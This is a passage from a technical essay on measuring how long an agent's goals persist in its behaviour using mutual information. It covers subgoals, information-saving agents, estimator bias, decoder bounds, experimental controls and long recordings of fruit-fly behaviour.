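Real subgoals are not independent of the final goal, since the planner phones marquee companies only because the party will be outdoors. Adding the information that behaviour carries about the final goal to the information it carries about the subgoal would therefore count some of it twice. Conditional mutual information avoids this. If U is the current subgoal and X is an observation, then

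I(X; G, U) = I(X; G) + I(X; U | G) = I(X; U) + I(X; G | U)

In the first version, the last term is what the subgoal adds for someone who already knows the final goal. In the second, it is what the final goal adds for someone who already knows the subgoal.

Suppose the planner is equally likely to have a garden party or a formal dinner in mind, and is always working on either the venue or the menu. For a garden party, the planner spends 80% of the time on the venue and 20% on the menu. For a dinner, the shares are reversed. Seeing which task the planner is doing gives an observer 1 bit of information about the task and 0.28 bits about the type of party. These figures add up to more than the 1 bit that the observation contains because they overlap. Someone who already knows the type of party gains only 0.72 bits by learning the task, and someone who already knows the task learns nothing more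 about the planner's present behaviour from the type of party.

Each task now ends with probability 0.02 per step, like the option above, and the planner then chooses the next task in the same proportions. The type of party never changes.

| Lag (steps) | Information shared by two observations (bits) | Shared once the type of party is known (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
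| 50 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| Very long | 0.096 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows only the information that the subgoal adds, which disappears once the planner has probably changed tasks. The final goal accounts for the plateau of 0.096 bits. For someone who knows the current task, the type of party adds no information about what the planner is doing now, but it adds 0.18 bits about what the planner will be doing in the distant future. A final goal can therefore seem irrelevant to current behaviour at every moment to someone who knows the subgoal, even though it determines which subgoals come next.

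Engineers use the same kind of measure when they build an agent from a planner that sets subgoals and a controller that carries them out. The controller receives a compressed description Z of its target G. In *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) call Z action-sufficient if I(A; G | S, Z) = 0, where A is the best action and S is the state. This means that once S and Z are known, the full target adds no information about which action to take.

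A description can fail this test even if it is enough to judge how good the agent's situation is. On a number line, the distance to the target determines how many steps remain but not whether to go left or right. Hyeon and colleagues found a similar failure in simulated tasks with cubes. When given perfect subgoals, a controller using descriptions learned by estimating value succeeded much less often than one using descriptions learned by choosing actions. So if the final goal seems to influence an action directly, the reason may be that the observer's description of the subgoal is incomplete.

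### How much of its goal an agent needs

van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, proposed an answer to where subgoals come from. They start from the assumption that organisms process as little information as they can, because processing it takes energy. (The human brain accounts for about 20% of the body's energy use.) They define relevant goal information as the smallest amount of information about its goal that an agent must use, on average, to choose actions that achieve a given level of performance. For any one policy, the amount it uses is I(G; A | S), the information that the goal and the action share once the state is known. The state matters because "go north" is useful for reaching a cell only from somewhere south of it. For the agent with two sites, this quantity is only 0.08 bits per step, since the agent usually stays where it is whatever its goal.

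van Dijk and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid of six rooms. The goal was equally likely to be any empty cell in the rooms, and the agent could move north, south, east or west. It received a reward on reaching the goal, which was worth 10% less for each step of delay. The agent could achieve close to 90% of the maximum performance with only half the goal information that the best policy required. This is possible because most of the cells an agent might be heading for often lie in the same general direction, so one default move suits nearly all of them.

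The amount of goal information also varied from cell to cell. It was high in the middle of the grid, where the goal could lie in any direction, and low at the edges and beside walls. It was often lower in a doorway than in the neighbouring cells, since only two moves are useful there. It peaked locally before the doorways, sometimes several cells away, most clearly where routes to different doorways crossed. The agent tended to travel from one peak to the next.

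A peak may still involve information that the agent has been using for some time. van Dijk and colleagues therefore also calculated how much of the information was new:

I(G; Aₜ | A₀…Aₜ₋₁, sₜ)

This is the information that the current action in state sₜ shares with the goal, beyond what the previous actions already reflected. They averaged it over sequences of up to five steps. A cell in front of a doorway could need almost the same total information as a cell elsewhere, but much more of it was new. The largest changes came at doorways and corners.

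On this basis, van Dijk and colleagues propose that an agent has achieved a subgoal when it begins to act on information about its goal that it had not used before. For example, a bee flying out to feed at first needs to know only which patch of flowers to visit. When it reaches the patch, it needs to know which individual flowers to visit. The bee's final goal hasn't changed, but a different part of it now affects what the bee does. In this account, subgoals are successive parts of a single goal, unlike the independent layers in the Gaussian example.

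The definition identifies subgoals without a programmer having to choose them. Van Dijk and Polani used these transitions to build options automatically in *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011). The subgoals still depend on the goal ensemble. If every possible goal were in one room, an agent already in that room would not have to choose a doorway, and the peaks in front of the doorways would disappear.

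In *InfoBot*, Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to neural networks by subtracting a penalty proportional to I(A; G | S) from the agent's reward. The agent then follows a default behaviour that suits many goals, and departs from it only at what they call decision states. In a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end of the crossbar, only the junction is a decision state, although every cell lies on a route to some goal. After training on mazes with two rooms, the agent learned to solve mazes with ten small rooms almost perfectly, while a standard agent without the penalty solved fewer than half.

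### Goals that the agent holds but doesn't show

van Dijk (2013), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, distinguishes a persistent memory, which holds the whole goal, from a small working memory, which holds only the part needed now. In a larger grid with several hundred possible goals, specifying the goal took 9.4 bits, but the best performance required only 1.06 bits of goal information per action. The agent could therefore remember its goal perfectly throughout a journey while each move reflected only about a ninth of it.

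Different parts of the goal also affect behaviour at different times. In the six-room grid, an agent outside the right room needs to know which doorway to head for, but not which cell it will finally visit. As it passes through the doorway, it can drop the information about the route there and load information about the cell. Van Dijk found a second kind of transition where the routes to several doorways cross. There the agent needs new information but can't yet discard much of the old, so it makes a decision without completing a stage of the journey.

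These transitions limit how much two distant windows can share. Suppose each of six rooms contains 100 possible goal cells, so the goal has 9.2 bits of entropy. If the early window ends before the agent reaches the goal's room, and its moves so far depend only on which room that is, the window can reveal at most 2.6 bits about the goal. The two windows can therefore share no more than 2.6 bits about the goal, even if the late window shows exactly where the agent stops. The agent held the other 6.6 bits all along, but they had no effect on its early behaviour.

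van Dijk and colleagues interpret this economy in two ways. From the agent's point of view, it is a least-commitment strategy. When north suits every goal and east suits only some of them, the agent goes north, and puts off choosing until it has to. If its goal changed on the way, its earlier moves would then be more likely to have been useful for the new goal too. Delay can have costs, as for a driver who swerves into a turning at the last moment, but the policy takes these into account if the rewards include them.

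The same policy also hides the goal from an observer. Mutual information is symmetric, so an agent's action reveals as much information about the goal as the agent needed to choose it. An agent can therefore conceal its goal without intending to deceive, merely by saving effort. Van Dijk also found that information-saving agents with different goals tended to use the same routes, in line with the doorways, so an observer who saw an agent on one of these routes would learn little about where it was going.

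Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent called Alice, who knew the goal, to signal or hide it. They trained her before she met Bob, who had to infer the goal from her behaviour. Alice learned to signal the goal when she was rewarded for a high I(A; G | S), the information her actions give about the goal in a given state, and to hide it when she was penalised for a high value. In two simple games, Bob earned more when Alice had learned to signal and less when she had learned to hide. If this information were zero, Alice's actions would not help Bob guess the goal better than chance, even though she still knew it.

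Sometimes the layout of the environment hides an agent's goal even when the agent isn't trying to hide it. Researchers who redesign environments to make goals easier to recognise measure this with worst-case distinctiveness, the length of the longest opening sequence of actions that plans for two different goals share. In an example from *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024), an agent can move up four times without revealing which goal it is pursuing. All four moves serve the goal, but an observer who saw only those moves might conclude that the agent had no particular goal.

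### When a decay curve can show a hierarchy

Many final goals share subgoals, which makes the layers hard to separate. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, infer goals from landmarks, the facts or actions that every successful plan for a goal must include. In one example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. Both RED and BED require putting E on D, so that step doesn't distinguish between them, whereas putting A on D indicates SAD. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018) weights each landmark by one divided by the number of candidate goals that need it, so a landmark that two goals share has a weight of ½.

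When different final goals share the same subgoals, an observer who compares single moments can miss the final goal completely. Suppose one goal requires an agent to cycle through cooking, cleaning and shopping in that order, and another requires the reverse order. If the tasks last irregular lengths of time but each takes up a third of the agent's time overall, two distant moments share practically no information. But any change of task reveals the order, so two distant windows that each include one change share the full bit of information about which goal the agent has.

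A shared subgoal can also outlast the final goal it served. Someone saving for a house may decide to travel the world instead and keep saving, so the saving lasts longer than either plan. In a decay curve, the saving would then look like the final goal and the house like a subgoal. Least-commitment behaviour makes subgoals more likely to outlast final goals, because it favours actions that remain useful when the goal changes.

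When an agent follows a routine, the information its behaviour shares across time can disappear and return. Suppose the planner works on the party only on Sundays, and that work always shows which of two equally likely parties is planned. Each week there is a 5% chance that the planner switches to the other party. One Sunday's behaviour then shares 0.71 bits of information with the next Sunday's, 0.55 bits with the Sunday after that, and 0.09 bits with the tenth Sunday after it, but none with the days in between. The decline across Sundays measures how long the goal lasts, while the zeros between them reflect only the timetable. An observer who compares whole weeks avoids these gaps, but one who compares days that are three days apart would find no lasting goal.

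With many layers, separate stages may not be visible. Suppose each layer lasts ten times as long as the one below it and contributes half as much variance. Increasing the lag tenfold then has nearly the same effect as moving every layer down one place, which halves the correlation. This is a power law, although each layer decays exponentially. With seven layers, lasting from 1 step to a million, the correlation is 0.32 at lag 10, 0.16 at lag 100 and 0.075 at lag 1,000. The decay becomes exponential only when the lag approaches the duration of the slowest layer. An approximately straight line on a logarithmic plot could therefore come from a hierarchy of aims, from a branching grammar like Lin and Tegmark's, or from something unrelated to aims. Mazzucato describes models in which groups of neurons of different sizes within one network produce a wide range of timescales.

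A correlation curve may not show how many layers there are, even when there are few. In the Gaussian example, replacing the 50-step layer with two layers that last 40 and 60 steps and have 15% of the variance each would change the correlation by less than 0.003 at any lag. An observer would need more than 100,000 independent pairs of observations to reduce the sampling error to that size.

A decay curve can reveal separate layers if their lifetimes differ by large factors, each layer noticeably affects behaviour, and the record is many times longer than the longest lifetime. The original three-layer example, with lifetimes of 2, 50 and 1,000 steps, meets the first two conditions. But a record of 10,000 steps covers only ten lifetimes of the final goal, so the estimated correlation at lag 200 would typically be off by about 0.08, half its true value.

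Even a long and accurate record shows only how long each layer lasts, not whether the shorter-lived layers serve the longest-lived one. To test that, an experimenter would have to replace the supposed final goal and see whether the agent's subgoals changed to suit the new one. The experimenter could also interrupt a subgoal, since an agent that still has its final goal should look for another way to reach it, as the planner does when the caterer cancels.

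## How can persistent goal information be measured?

An experimenter who assigns goals by coin toss knows the goal of each run, so they can measure I(G; X), the information that a window of behaviour X carries about the goal G. Someone who films a wild animal rarely knows its goals, so they can only measure I(X; Y), the information that two windows of behaviour, X and Y, carry about each other.

The first measurement can establish that the goal affects behaviour in that window. If it finds an effect a month after the coin toss, the information has lasted a month, and repeating the measurement with later windows gives a decay curve for the goal alone. The second measurement can establish only that something lasts, which could be a goal, a limp or a preference for one corner. A low value doesn't rule out a goal, because the animal may have been asleep during one of the windows.

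Known goals also help with the second measurement. Rearranging the lower bound that applied to the two-site agent gives

I(X; Y) ≥ I(G; X) + I(G; Y) − H(G)

If the goal has 1 bit of entropy and each window contains 0.8 bits of information about it, the windows must share at least 0.6 bits. An experimenter can also calculate I(X; Y) separately for each group of runs with the same goal. Any information the windows still share within a group comes from something other than the goal.

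### Why direct counting overstates the information

The obvious method, counting how often each pair of values occurs and putting the frequencies into the formula for mutual information, gives a result that is too high on average. If there are twenty runs, ten with each goal, and every window differs from all the others in some detail, then each window occurs with only one goal. In the counts, behaviour appears to identify the goal perfectly, so the formula returns the full 1 bit even if the goal had no effect. The same problem is milder in larger samples. When two variables are independent, chance makes the observed frequencies depart slightly from independence, and every departure raises the estimate because mutual information can't be negative.

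Suppose X has r possible values, Y has s, and there are n independent pairs of observations. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) proves that for large n the average excess is approximately

(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits

Berman, Choi and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the stereotyped behaviour of freely moving fruit flies*, divided the movements of walking flies into 122 states, such as running and wing grooming. A fly's states at two moments can combine in 14,884 ways, so reducing the bias to 0.01 bits takes about a million independent pairs. The table applies the formula to other comparisons.

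| What is compared | Possible values of each | Independent pairs needed for a bias of 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fly's state at two moments | 122 and 122 | 1,060,000 |
| One of two goals with a fly's state | 2 and 122 | 8,700 |
| Two windows of nine positions each (two-site agent) | 512 and 512 | 18,800,000 |
| Majority votes from the same two windows | 2 and 2 | 72 |

Knowing the goal reduces the data needed by a factor of about 120 in the fly example. Simplifying the windows can reduce the data needed far more, and it loses almost no information for the two-site agent, whose votes from distant windows still share 0.98 bits. *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) explains that simplification is valid because of the data-processing inequality. Simplified windows can't share more information than the originals, so their mutual information is a lower bound on that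 of the originals. But analysts have to choose the simplification without looking at the data they will measure, or they may pick one that happens to match the noise.

Recordings also contain far fewer independent pairs than frames. Berman and colleagues filmed each fly for an hour at 100 frames per second, which gives 360,000 frames. In that hour a fly changes state only about 10,000 times, as Alba, Berman and colleagues (2020) note in *Exploring a strongly non-Markovian animal behavior*, and there are about as many possible transitions between states. Even those changes aren't independent. Bialek and Shaevitz (2023), in *Long time scales, individual differences, and scale invariance in animal behavior*, found that the variance in their estimates of how often flies were in each state fell only as the 0.36th power of the recording time. At that rate, reducing the variance tenfold would take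 about 600 times as much recording, compared with ten times as much if the samples were independent.

Data are scarcest for the goal. If each run has one goal, twenty runs of 10,000 steps each provide 200,000 steps but only twenty goals.

Subtracting the expected bias helps when the bias is already small. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compared four standard corrections on data from neural networks. When the data were too sparse, subtracting the bias given by the formula above produced impossible estimates, as low as −3.2 bits. The other corrections also failed, but their errors were harder to notice because the estimates weren't obviously impossible. Paninski adds that the usual confidence intervals can drastically understate the error, so an estimate with a narrow interval may still be wrong.

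A safer procedure is to check how the estimate depends on the amount of data. In *Decomposing Non-Markovian History Dependence*, Leighton and Lynn (2025) repeated their calculation on different fractions of a set of fly recordings and extrapolated the trend to an infinite amount of data. They shuffled each recording in time, which destroys any real dependence on the past, and ran the same analysis. They treated an estimate as unreliable when the shuffled data did not give zero within the margin of error.

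### Guessing the goal from behaviour

When the goals are known, an experimenter can avoid counting windows altogether. The method is to train a model, called a decoder, to guess the goal from a window, and then to test it on runs that it has not seen. If q(G | X) is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct goal, then

I(G; X) ≥ H(G) + average of log₂ q(G | X)

David Barber and Felix Agakov published this bound in 2003. If a decoder gave each goal its true probability given the window, the two sides would be equal. Any other decoder scores worse on average, which lowers the bound. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the bound often can't be calculated, because it requires the entropy of the variable being guessed. But an experimenter who assigned the goals knows that entropy exactly.

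Fano's inequality, which gives the lower bound on goal revelation, requires only the decoder's error rate, e. Given the decoder's guess, finding out whether it is right takes h(e) bits on average. If it is wrong, identifying the right goal among the other N − 1 takes at most log₂ (N − 1) more bits. The remaining uncertainty about the goal is therefore at most h(e) + e log₂ (N − 1), and subtracting this from the goal's entropy gives a lower bound on the information.

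Suppose there are four equally likely goals, so the goal has 2 bits of entropy, and a decoder picks the right one in 80% of test runs. Fano's inequality then implies that the decoder's input carries at least 0.96 bits of information about the goal. The Barber–Agakov bound also depends on the probability the decoder assigned to the correct goal in each run. In the table, the decoder divides the probability not assigned to its chosen goal equally among the other three.

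| Probability the decoder gives to its guess | Barber–Agakov bound (bits) |
|---|---|
| 80% on every run | 0.96 |
| 98% on half the runs and 62% on the rest, and right that often in each half | 1.13 |
| 99% on every run | 0.34 |

The second decoder does better because it distinguishes clear windows from unclear ones. The third is overconfident and is penalised heavily for the fifth of runs in which it is wrong. Both bounds are also uncertain because they are estimated from a limited number of test runs. With 100 test runs, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the true accuracy were 72%, two standard errors lower, Fano's bound would fall to 0.70 bits.

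A decoder doesn't have to be a neural network. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that their lower bound for overlapping goals is also a Barber–Agakov bound, given by the best decoder that uses only the set of goals a trajectory satisfies.

Because these are lower bounds, a decoder's failure does not show that the information is absent. Success can also mislead when the decoder reads an agent's internal states, because a powerful decoder might work out a plan that the agent never formed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) checked for this by varying the size of decoders that predicted an agent's moves in a navigation task. A two-layer network predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, and a four-layer network did worse. If the decoders had been solving the task themselves, the larger one should have done better.

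### What a sample can prove

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can guarantee a large lower bound from a small sample without assumptions about the distribution. Take any procedure whose lower bound is correct with 99% confidence, whatever the distribution. Given N independent pairs, where N is at least 50, it will report at most

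2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits

with a probability of at least 96%. For 1,000 pairs the ceiling is 27 bits, and each doubling of the sample raises it by 2 bits.

For example, suppose an observer has early and late windows from 1,000 planners, each window reveals the planner's whole guest list, and no two planners have the same list. If every possible list of forty guests is equally likely, the windows share 40 bits. But the observer would probably also see no repeats if the planners were choosing from only 50 million lists, since the chance of any repeat among 1,000 choices would be about 1%. The windows would then share only 25.6 bits. The sample can't distinguish the two cases, so a trustworthy lower bound cannot exceed 25.6 bits. Certifying all 40 bits would take at least 86,000 pairs of windows.

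The limit does not apply if the experimenter chose the lists by coin toss, because the entropy of the goal is then known and only the decoder's average score has to be estimated. For example, a decoder might recover the right list in all 1,000 test runs. To limit how much a mistake can lower its score, the decoder spreads half its probability evenly over all the lists, which lowers the bound by 1 bit. Allowing for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard inequality for averages, lowers it by about 2 more bits, to 37 bits at 99% confidence.

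When the goals are unknown, a matching test can estimate the information shared between two windows. A model receives an early window and K late ones, and must pick the late window that came from the same run. Poole and colleagues prove that the model's average score gives a lower bound on the shared information, but the score can't exceed log₂ K. With 128 candidates, that limit is 7 bits, which is plenty for a choice between two sites but far too little for a guest list. Some other neural estimators have no such limit, but Poole and colleagues show that the estimates from one popular method, MINE, are neither upper nor lower bounds.

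Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, found that neural estimators can be reliable when a few hidden variables account for everything the two observations share. In that case, the amount of data needed depends on the number of hidden variables, not on how many numbers each observation contains. In tests on synthetic data, their method gave reliable estimates from as few as 256 pairs of observations with 500 numbers each. It also repeats the estimate on subsets of the data and flags results that don't stabilise. If goals are most of what survives at long lags, mutual information should be easier to estimate this way between distant windows than between neighbouring ones, which share many details.

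### Controls

An accurate estimate can still lead to a false conclusion about goals. The first control is to shuffle the goals across runs and repeat the whole analysis, including the decoder's training. The true information is then zero, so anything the analysis finds is bias or overfitting that could have been mistaken for an effect of the goal. Every window from a run should receive the same shuffled goal. If each run is cut into 100 windows and the decoder is trained on half of them, it may learn to recognise each run by its lighting and recall the goal that goes with it. Shuffling whole runs exposes this mistake because the decoder can still predict the shuffled goals. Shuffling separate windows hides it because windows from the same run no longer share a goal. The control also needs enough runs. With two runs for each of two goals, there are only six ways to assign the goals, and the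 real assignment gives the same information as the one with the goals swapped. Even the best possible result would therefore arise by chance a third of the time.

Shuffling can't detect environmental differences that correlate with the goal. If robots that fetch water work in a kitchen and robots that fetch tools work in a garage, their camera images will reveal the goal for as long as they run, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the robots remember it. Experimenters can prevent this by holding the environment fixed or by combining every goal with every environment. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) used the second method. It gave a language model lists of small programming tasks and recorded the output of selected attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier text. The outputs at the start of a task were more similar to those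 recorded while the model wrote the code for that task than to those for a different task in the same program. They were also more similar to outputs for the same task in another programming language than to those for the different task, so the similarity depended on the task rather than its surroundings.

The instructions, however, stayed in the prompt throughout. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps re-reading its goal from the instructions and comparing it with the code written so far, rather than carrying the goal forward itself. If so, the persistent copy of the goal is in the environment. To test whether an agent can retain a goal by itself, an experimenter has to remove the instructions once the agent has started.

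Starting states can mislead in a similar way. An agent might ignore its goal and switch between two sites with probability 0.05 per step, but start at the site matching its goal in 90% of runs. After five steps, its position would still share 0.17 bits of information with the goal. Calculating the information separately for each starting site and averaging the results (conditioning on the starting state) correctly gives zero. Without this correction, an analyst could mistake the lingering effect of the starting state for pursuit of the goal.

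Pooled recordings of several animals can show a plateau even if no animal has a lasting goal, because each individual has what Bialek and Shaevitz call "an infinite memory of its own identity". Ten animals with recognisably different gaits would produce a plateau of up to 3.3 bits. Analysing each animal separately removes this effect, but each must have had several goals, because otherwise its goal can't be separated from its identity. The decoder can also be tested on animals that were not in its training data, since it can't succeed by recognising them. Conversely, slow changes within each animal can look like permanent differences between animals, and Bialek and Shaevitz developed a method based on variance to separate the two.

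An estimate from a single window length and lag can be too high or too low. At short lags, an unfinished movement may look like a goal. Short windows may miss a goal that shows only in the order of tasks, and a lag that isn't a whole number of weeks may miss one that shows only on Sundays. Varying the window length and lag reveals these errors, but reporting only the highest value from many combinations biases the estimate upward. The shuffled data should go through the same search so that the baseline reflects this bias.

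The last control is to replace the goal midway. Without it, an analyst may conclude that a goal still guides behaviour when only its earlier effects remain. If a farmer gives up on a barn after laying the foundations, both the foundations and the farmer's later walks around them will reveal the original plan for years. If the experimenter draws the second goal independently of the first, later behaviour should carry information about the second and lose what it carried about the first. The two-site agent passes this test within a few steps, as quickly as it returns to the right site after someone moves it to the wrong one. Partway through a task, Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what the selected attention heads read from the instructions, and the model switched to writing code for a different task.

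## What do long recordings of behaviour show?

A fruit fly's behaviour stays related to what it was doing minutes earlier, even in an empty arena with no task. Flies are the best-measured case because a camera can film them for hours or days and software can label every movement, but nobody knows what goals, if any, these flies had. For agents built from language models, experimenters know the goal exactly because they write it into the agent's instructions. However, they have mostly scored how well the agent keeps to the goal, not how much information its behaviour carries about that goal.

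### An hour in an empty arena

The best-known recordings are hour-long films of 59 male flies, each walking alone in a shallow, featureless dish. Berman and colleagues used them to catalogue the flies' movements, and the catalogued actions fill about half of a fly's time. In *Predictability and hierarchy in Drosophila behavior*, Berman, Bialek and Shaevitz (2016) asked how long a fly's current action helps to predict later ones. They distinguished 117 actions and measured time by the number of changes from one action to another. Each fly made about 11,000 such changes.

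In a Markov chain built from the flies' own one-step transition probabilities, the slowest-fading memory lasted about 29 transitions, so after 100 transitions the chain's state was almost independent of its starting state. The flies' actions still depended on the starting action after 100 transitions, and even after 1,000. The rate at which this dependence faded also fell by nearly a factor of 100 as the lag grew, whereas in a Markov chain it would have stayed the same.

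Berman and colleagues conclude that flies have internal states, not visible on camera, that hold memory across at least 1,000 transitions. They suggest hunger and reproductive drive as examples. They put the duration at roughly 20 minutes, although at 11,000 transitions an hour, 1,000 transitions would take between five and six minutes. Both figures are far longer than the average time between changes of action, a third of a second.

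They used the information bottleneck method to find out which features of the present matter for the distant future. The method sorts the actions into a few groups, Z, and is designed to keep as much information as possible about the action τ transitions later, I(Z; Sₙ₊τ), for a given amount of information about the current one, I(Z; Sₙ). They solved this problem separately for every number of groups from 2 to 25, at lags of up to 5,000 transitions. The method doesn't require the solutions to nest, so a new group could have drawn its members from several old ones. But new groups mostly arose when an old one split, and the groupings therefore formed something close to a tree at every lag.

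Fine groupings helped to predict the near future, and coarse ones were sufficient for the distant future, as one would expect if the details of behaviour fade before its broader features. Alba and colleagues note that the best division into two groups separates moving from idling almost perfectly. A fly that is restless now will probably still be restless in a few minutes, but that could reflect its age or hunger as easily as a goal.

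Alba and colleagues reduced the same recordings to a sequence made up of two symbols, one for a range of fast movements and the other for walking and idling. They chose this grouping because it best preserved information from one action to the next. Although they considered only one-step information when choosing it, symbols about 1,000 transitions apart were still measurably correlated.

They then looked for the least structured model that reproduces these correlations. In this model, every pair of moments is directly linked, and the strength of the link falls with the square of the time between them, so a moment 100 transitions away has a ten-thousandth of the influence of a neighbouring one. Physicists developed such models, called Ising models, for rows of magnetic atoms. The same model can be rewritten without direct links, so that each moment depends only on a hidden internal bias that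 changes over time. We therefore can't tell from the recordings whether a fly is reacting to its own past behaviour or has a slowly changing inner state.

A model with hidden states would need an effectively infinite number of them to match the inverse-square law exactly. This is a difficulty for any simple account in which the fly switches among a few aims, each with its own typical duration. But it doesn't refute such an account, because a few layers with widely spaced lifetimes can approximate a power law over the range that an hour's recording covers.

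### Long memory or lasting identity?

Pooling 59 flies provides more data but introduces lasting differences between individuals. If one fly grooms more than the others throughout its life, two observations of it an hour apart will resemble each other even if it forgets everything within a second. This is why Bialek and Shaevitz remark that an individual has an infinite memory of its own identity.

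A preference for turning left or right is a real example. Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort (2014), in *Neuronal control of locomotor handedness in Drosophila*, found that flies differ strikingly in their left-right choices as they walk, and identified neurons that regulate how strong these biases are. Suppose that half of the flies turn right 70% of the time and the other half 30%, and that each fly's turns are otherwise independent. Two turns by the same fly then share about 0.02 bits of information, however far apart they are. If an observer instead records the more common direction in each of two sets of 100 turns by the same fly, the two results share almost one bit. A lasting goal with two equally likely values would produce the same curve.

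Subtracting averages does not solve the problem. To measure a correlation, an analyst must subtract the resemblance expected by chance, which depends on how often flies perform each action on average. If the analyst uses each fly's own average over the hour, the correlations have to cancel out over the recording, which distorts the long-range ones. Using the average of all the flies leaves in the individual differences, which look like long memory.

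Bialek and Shaevitz avoided both errors by measuring how much flies differ from one another in windows of different lengths. For each fly, they calculated the share of a window that it spent in each state. They then took the variance of these shares across flies and added up the variances for all the states. Chance fluctuations average out as the window grows, but real differences between flies remain. The results fitted the curve

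V(T) = A (T / 0.01 s)^(−0.36) + B

where T is the length of the window, A sets the size of the chance fluctuations and B is the variance due to lasting differences. If flies forgot quickly, the chance part would fall as 1/T in long windows. The much slower fall, which held from about 7 seconds to an hour, means that the correlation between two moments also falls as the 0.36th power of the lag. Each tenfold increase in the lag leaves about 44% of the correlation. Since mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of a weak correlation, about 19% of the information remains.

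Long memory can also make flies look more different than they are. If one fly happens to spend most of an hour grooming and another spends most of it walking, it is tempting to conclude that they have different temperaments. But each fly may simply have been in a long phase that an hour was too short to average out. Bialek and Shaevitz report that the variance between flies over the full hour was about five times their best estimate of the real individual differences, which contributed less than 1% of the total variance in behaviour. (Their fitted values, A = 0.936 and B = 0.0060, imply a factor of about 2.6. On either figure, most of the apparent difference is chance.)

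If the same curve continued beyond an hour, the differences due to chance would shrink to the size of the real differences after about three and a half hours, and to a tenth of that size after nearly three months.

Small differences can identify an individual if the recording is long enough. Takahashi and El Hady (2026), in *Statistical mechanics of spontaneous behavior*, analysed 47 recordings lasting 1.3 to 7.8 days and found that the typical duration of the behaviour that took up the most time identified the individual fly. Persistence also varies from fly to fly. *Interpretable model-free inference of parametric variation across time-series data* (2026) examined the walking speeds of 1,143 flies in narrow tubes. One of the two main ways the flies differed correlated closely (0.81) with how much information a fly's speed shared with its speed 6.7 minutes later.

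*Individuality across environmental context in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that a fly's individual behaviour changed little over days but could change a lot when its situation changed. An analyst therefore can't measure a fly's habits once and subtract them in every situation.

### What each earlier moment adds

A correlation between two distant moments may arise because the earlier one affects the later one directly, or because it affects the moments in between. Leighton and Lynn separate these cases. Let hₖ be the uncertainty about a system's next state for someone who knows its previous k states. The contribution of order k is then

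Iₖ = hₖ₋₁ − hₖ

which is the information that the state k steps back adds once all the later ones are known. For a Markov chain, only I₁ is above zero.

Ordinary correlations can miss this structure. Suppose each symbol in a sequence is either 0 or 1 and depends on the two before it. 90% of the time, it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither of the two symbols alone helps predict the next one, but together they provide 0.53 bits of information about it. All of this information belongs to I₂. The ordinary correlations are zero at lags of one and two steps and first appear at a lag of three, even though no symbol depends directly on the one three steps before it.

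Slow correlations can arise without long memory. Leighton and Lynn cite a particle that jitters in a valley whose sides rise only logarithmically. Its next move depends only on its present position, so the process is Markovian, yet its correlations can fall as a power law because the particle sometimes wanders far out and takes a long time to return. Lin and Tegmark's theorem that correlations decay exponentially doesn't apply here, because it covers chains with finitely many states. Systems with many interacting parts can behave similarly near a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetisation.

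A system with long memory can also look like one with short memory. One example is a system that copies its own past. At each step it selects the state k steps back with probability ρ(k), and either copies that state, with probability α, or takes the opposite state. If ρ(k) falls as a power law, k^(−s), with s greater than 2, the system depends directly on its distant past, but its correlations at first decay exponentially, like those of a short-memory process. They follow a power law only after a threshold, and for suitable s and α that threshold can lie beyond the end of any recording. The order-by-order contributions still reveal the long memory, because at large k they are proportional to ρ(k)².

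Leighton and Lynn applied the method to 45 flies recorded for several days, with behaviour reduced to "active" or "inactive". They could estimate contributions reliably only up to about 20 steps back. To look further back, up to 16 minutes, they cut the recordings into blocks and kept one random frame from each. At the finest resolution the flies seemed almost Markovian, since a fly rarely starts or stops moving within a hundredth of a second. With longer blocks, Iₖ fell roughly as k^−2.3, and it followed the same curve when the blocks became more than 100 times longer. For every order from 2 to 10, the contribution was greatest at a lag of about 7.4 seconds.

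They note that this is similar to the timescale of working memory in flies, and suggest that memory may drive the strongest dependencies. The match is suggestive, but they did not test this explanation by manipulating memory.

The ordinary correlations in these recordings fell as the lag to the power −0.18. Leighton and Lynn call this consistent with Bialek and Shaevitz, who also report the number 0.18. But in that paper 0.18 is a scaling dimension, and the correlation falls with twice that exponent, 0.36, so the two results agree less closely than they appear to. The longer recordings cover several days and nights and use only two states, which may account for the difference.

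Flies may have goals that last longer than 7 seconds, even though the peak is there. If an observer notes the position of the two-site agent every ten steps, any two observations share 0.32 bits. But once the latest observation is known, the one before it adds only 0.09 bits about the next position. The third most recent adds 0.06 bits and the fourth 0.02, because each mostly repeats evidence about the goal that later observations already provide. So even a permanent goal produces contributions that shrink quickly with each order, and comparing distant windows directly is a better way to detect one.

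### Slow decay without a lasting aim

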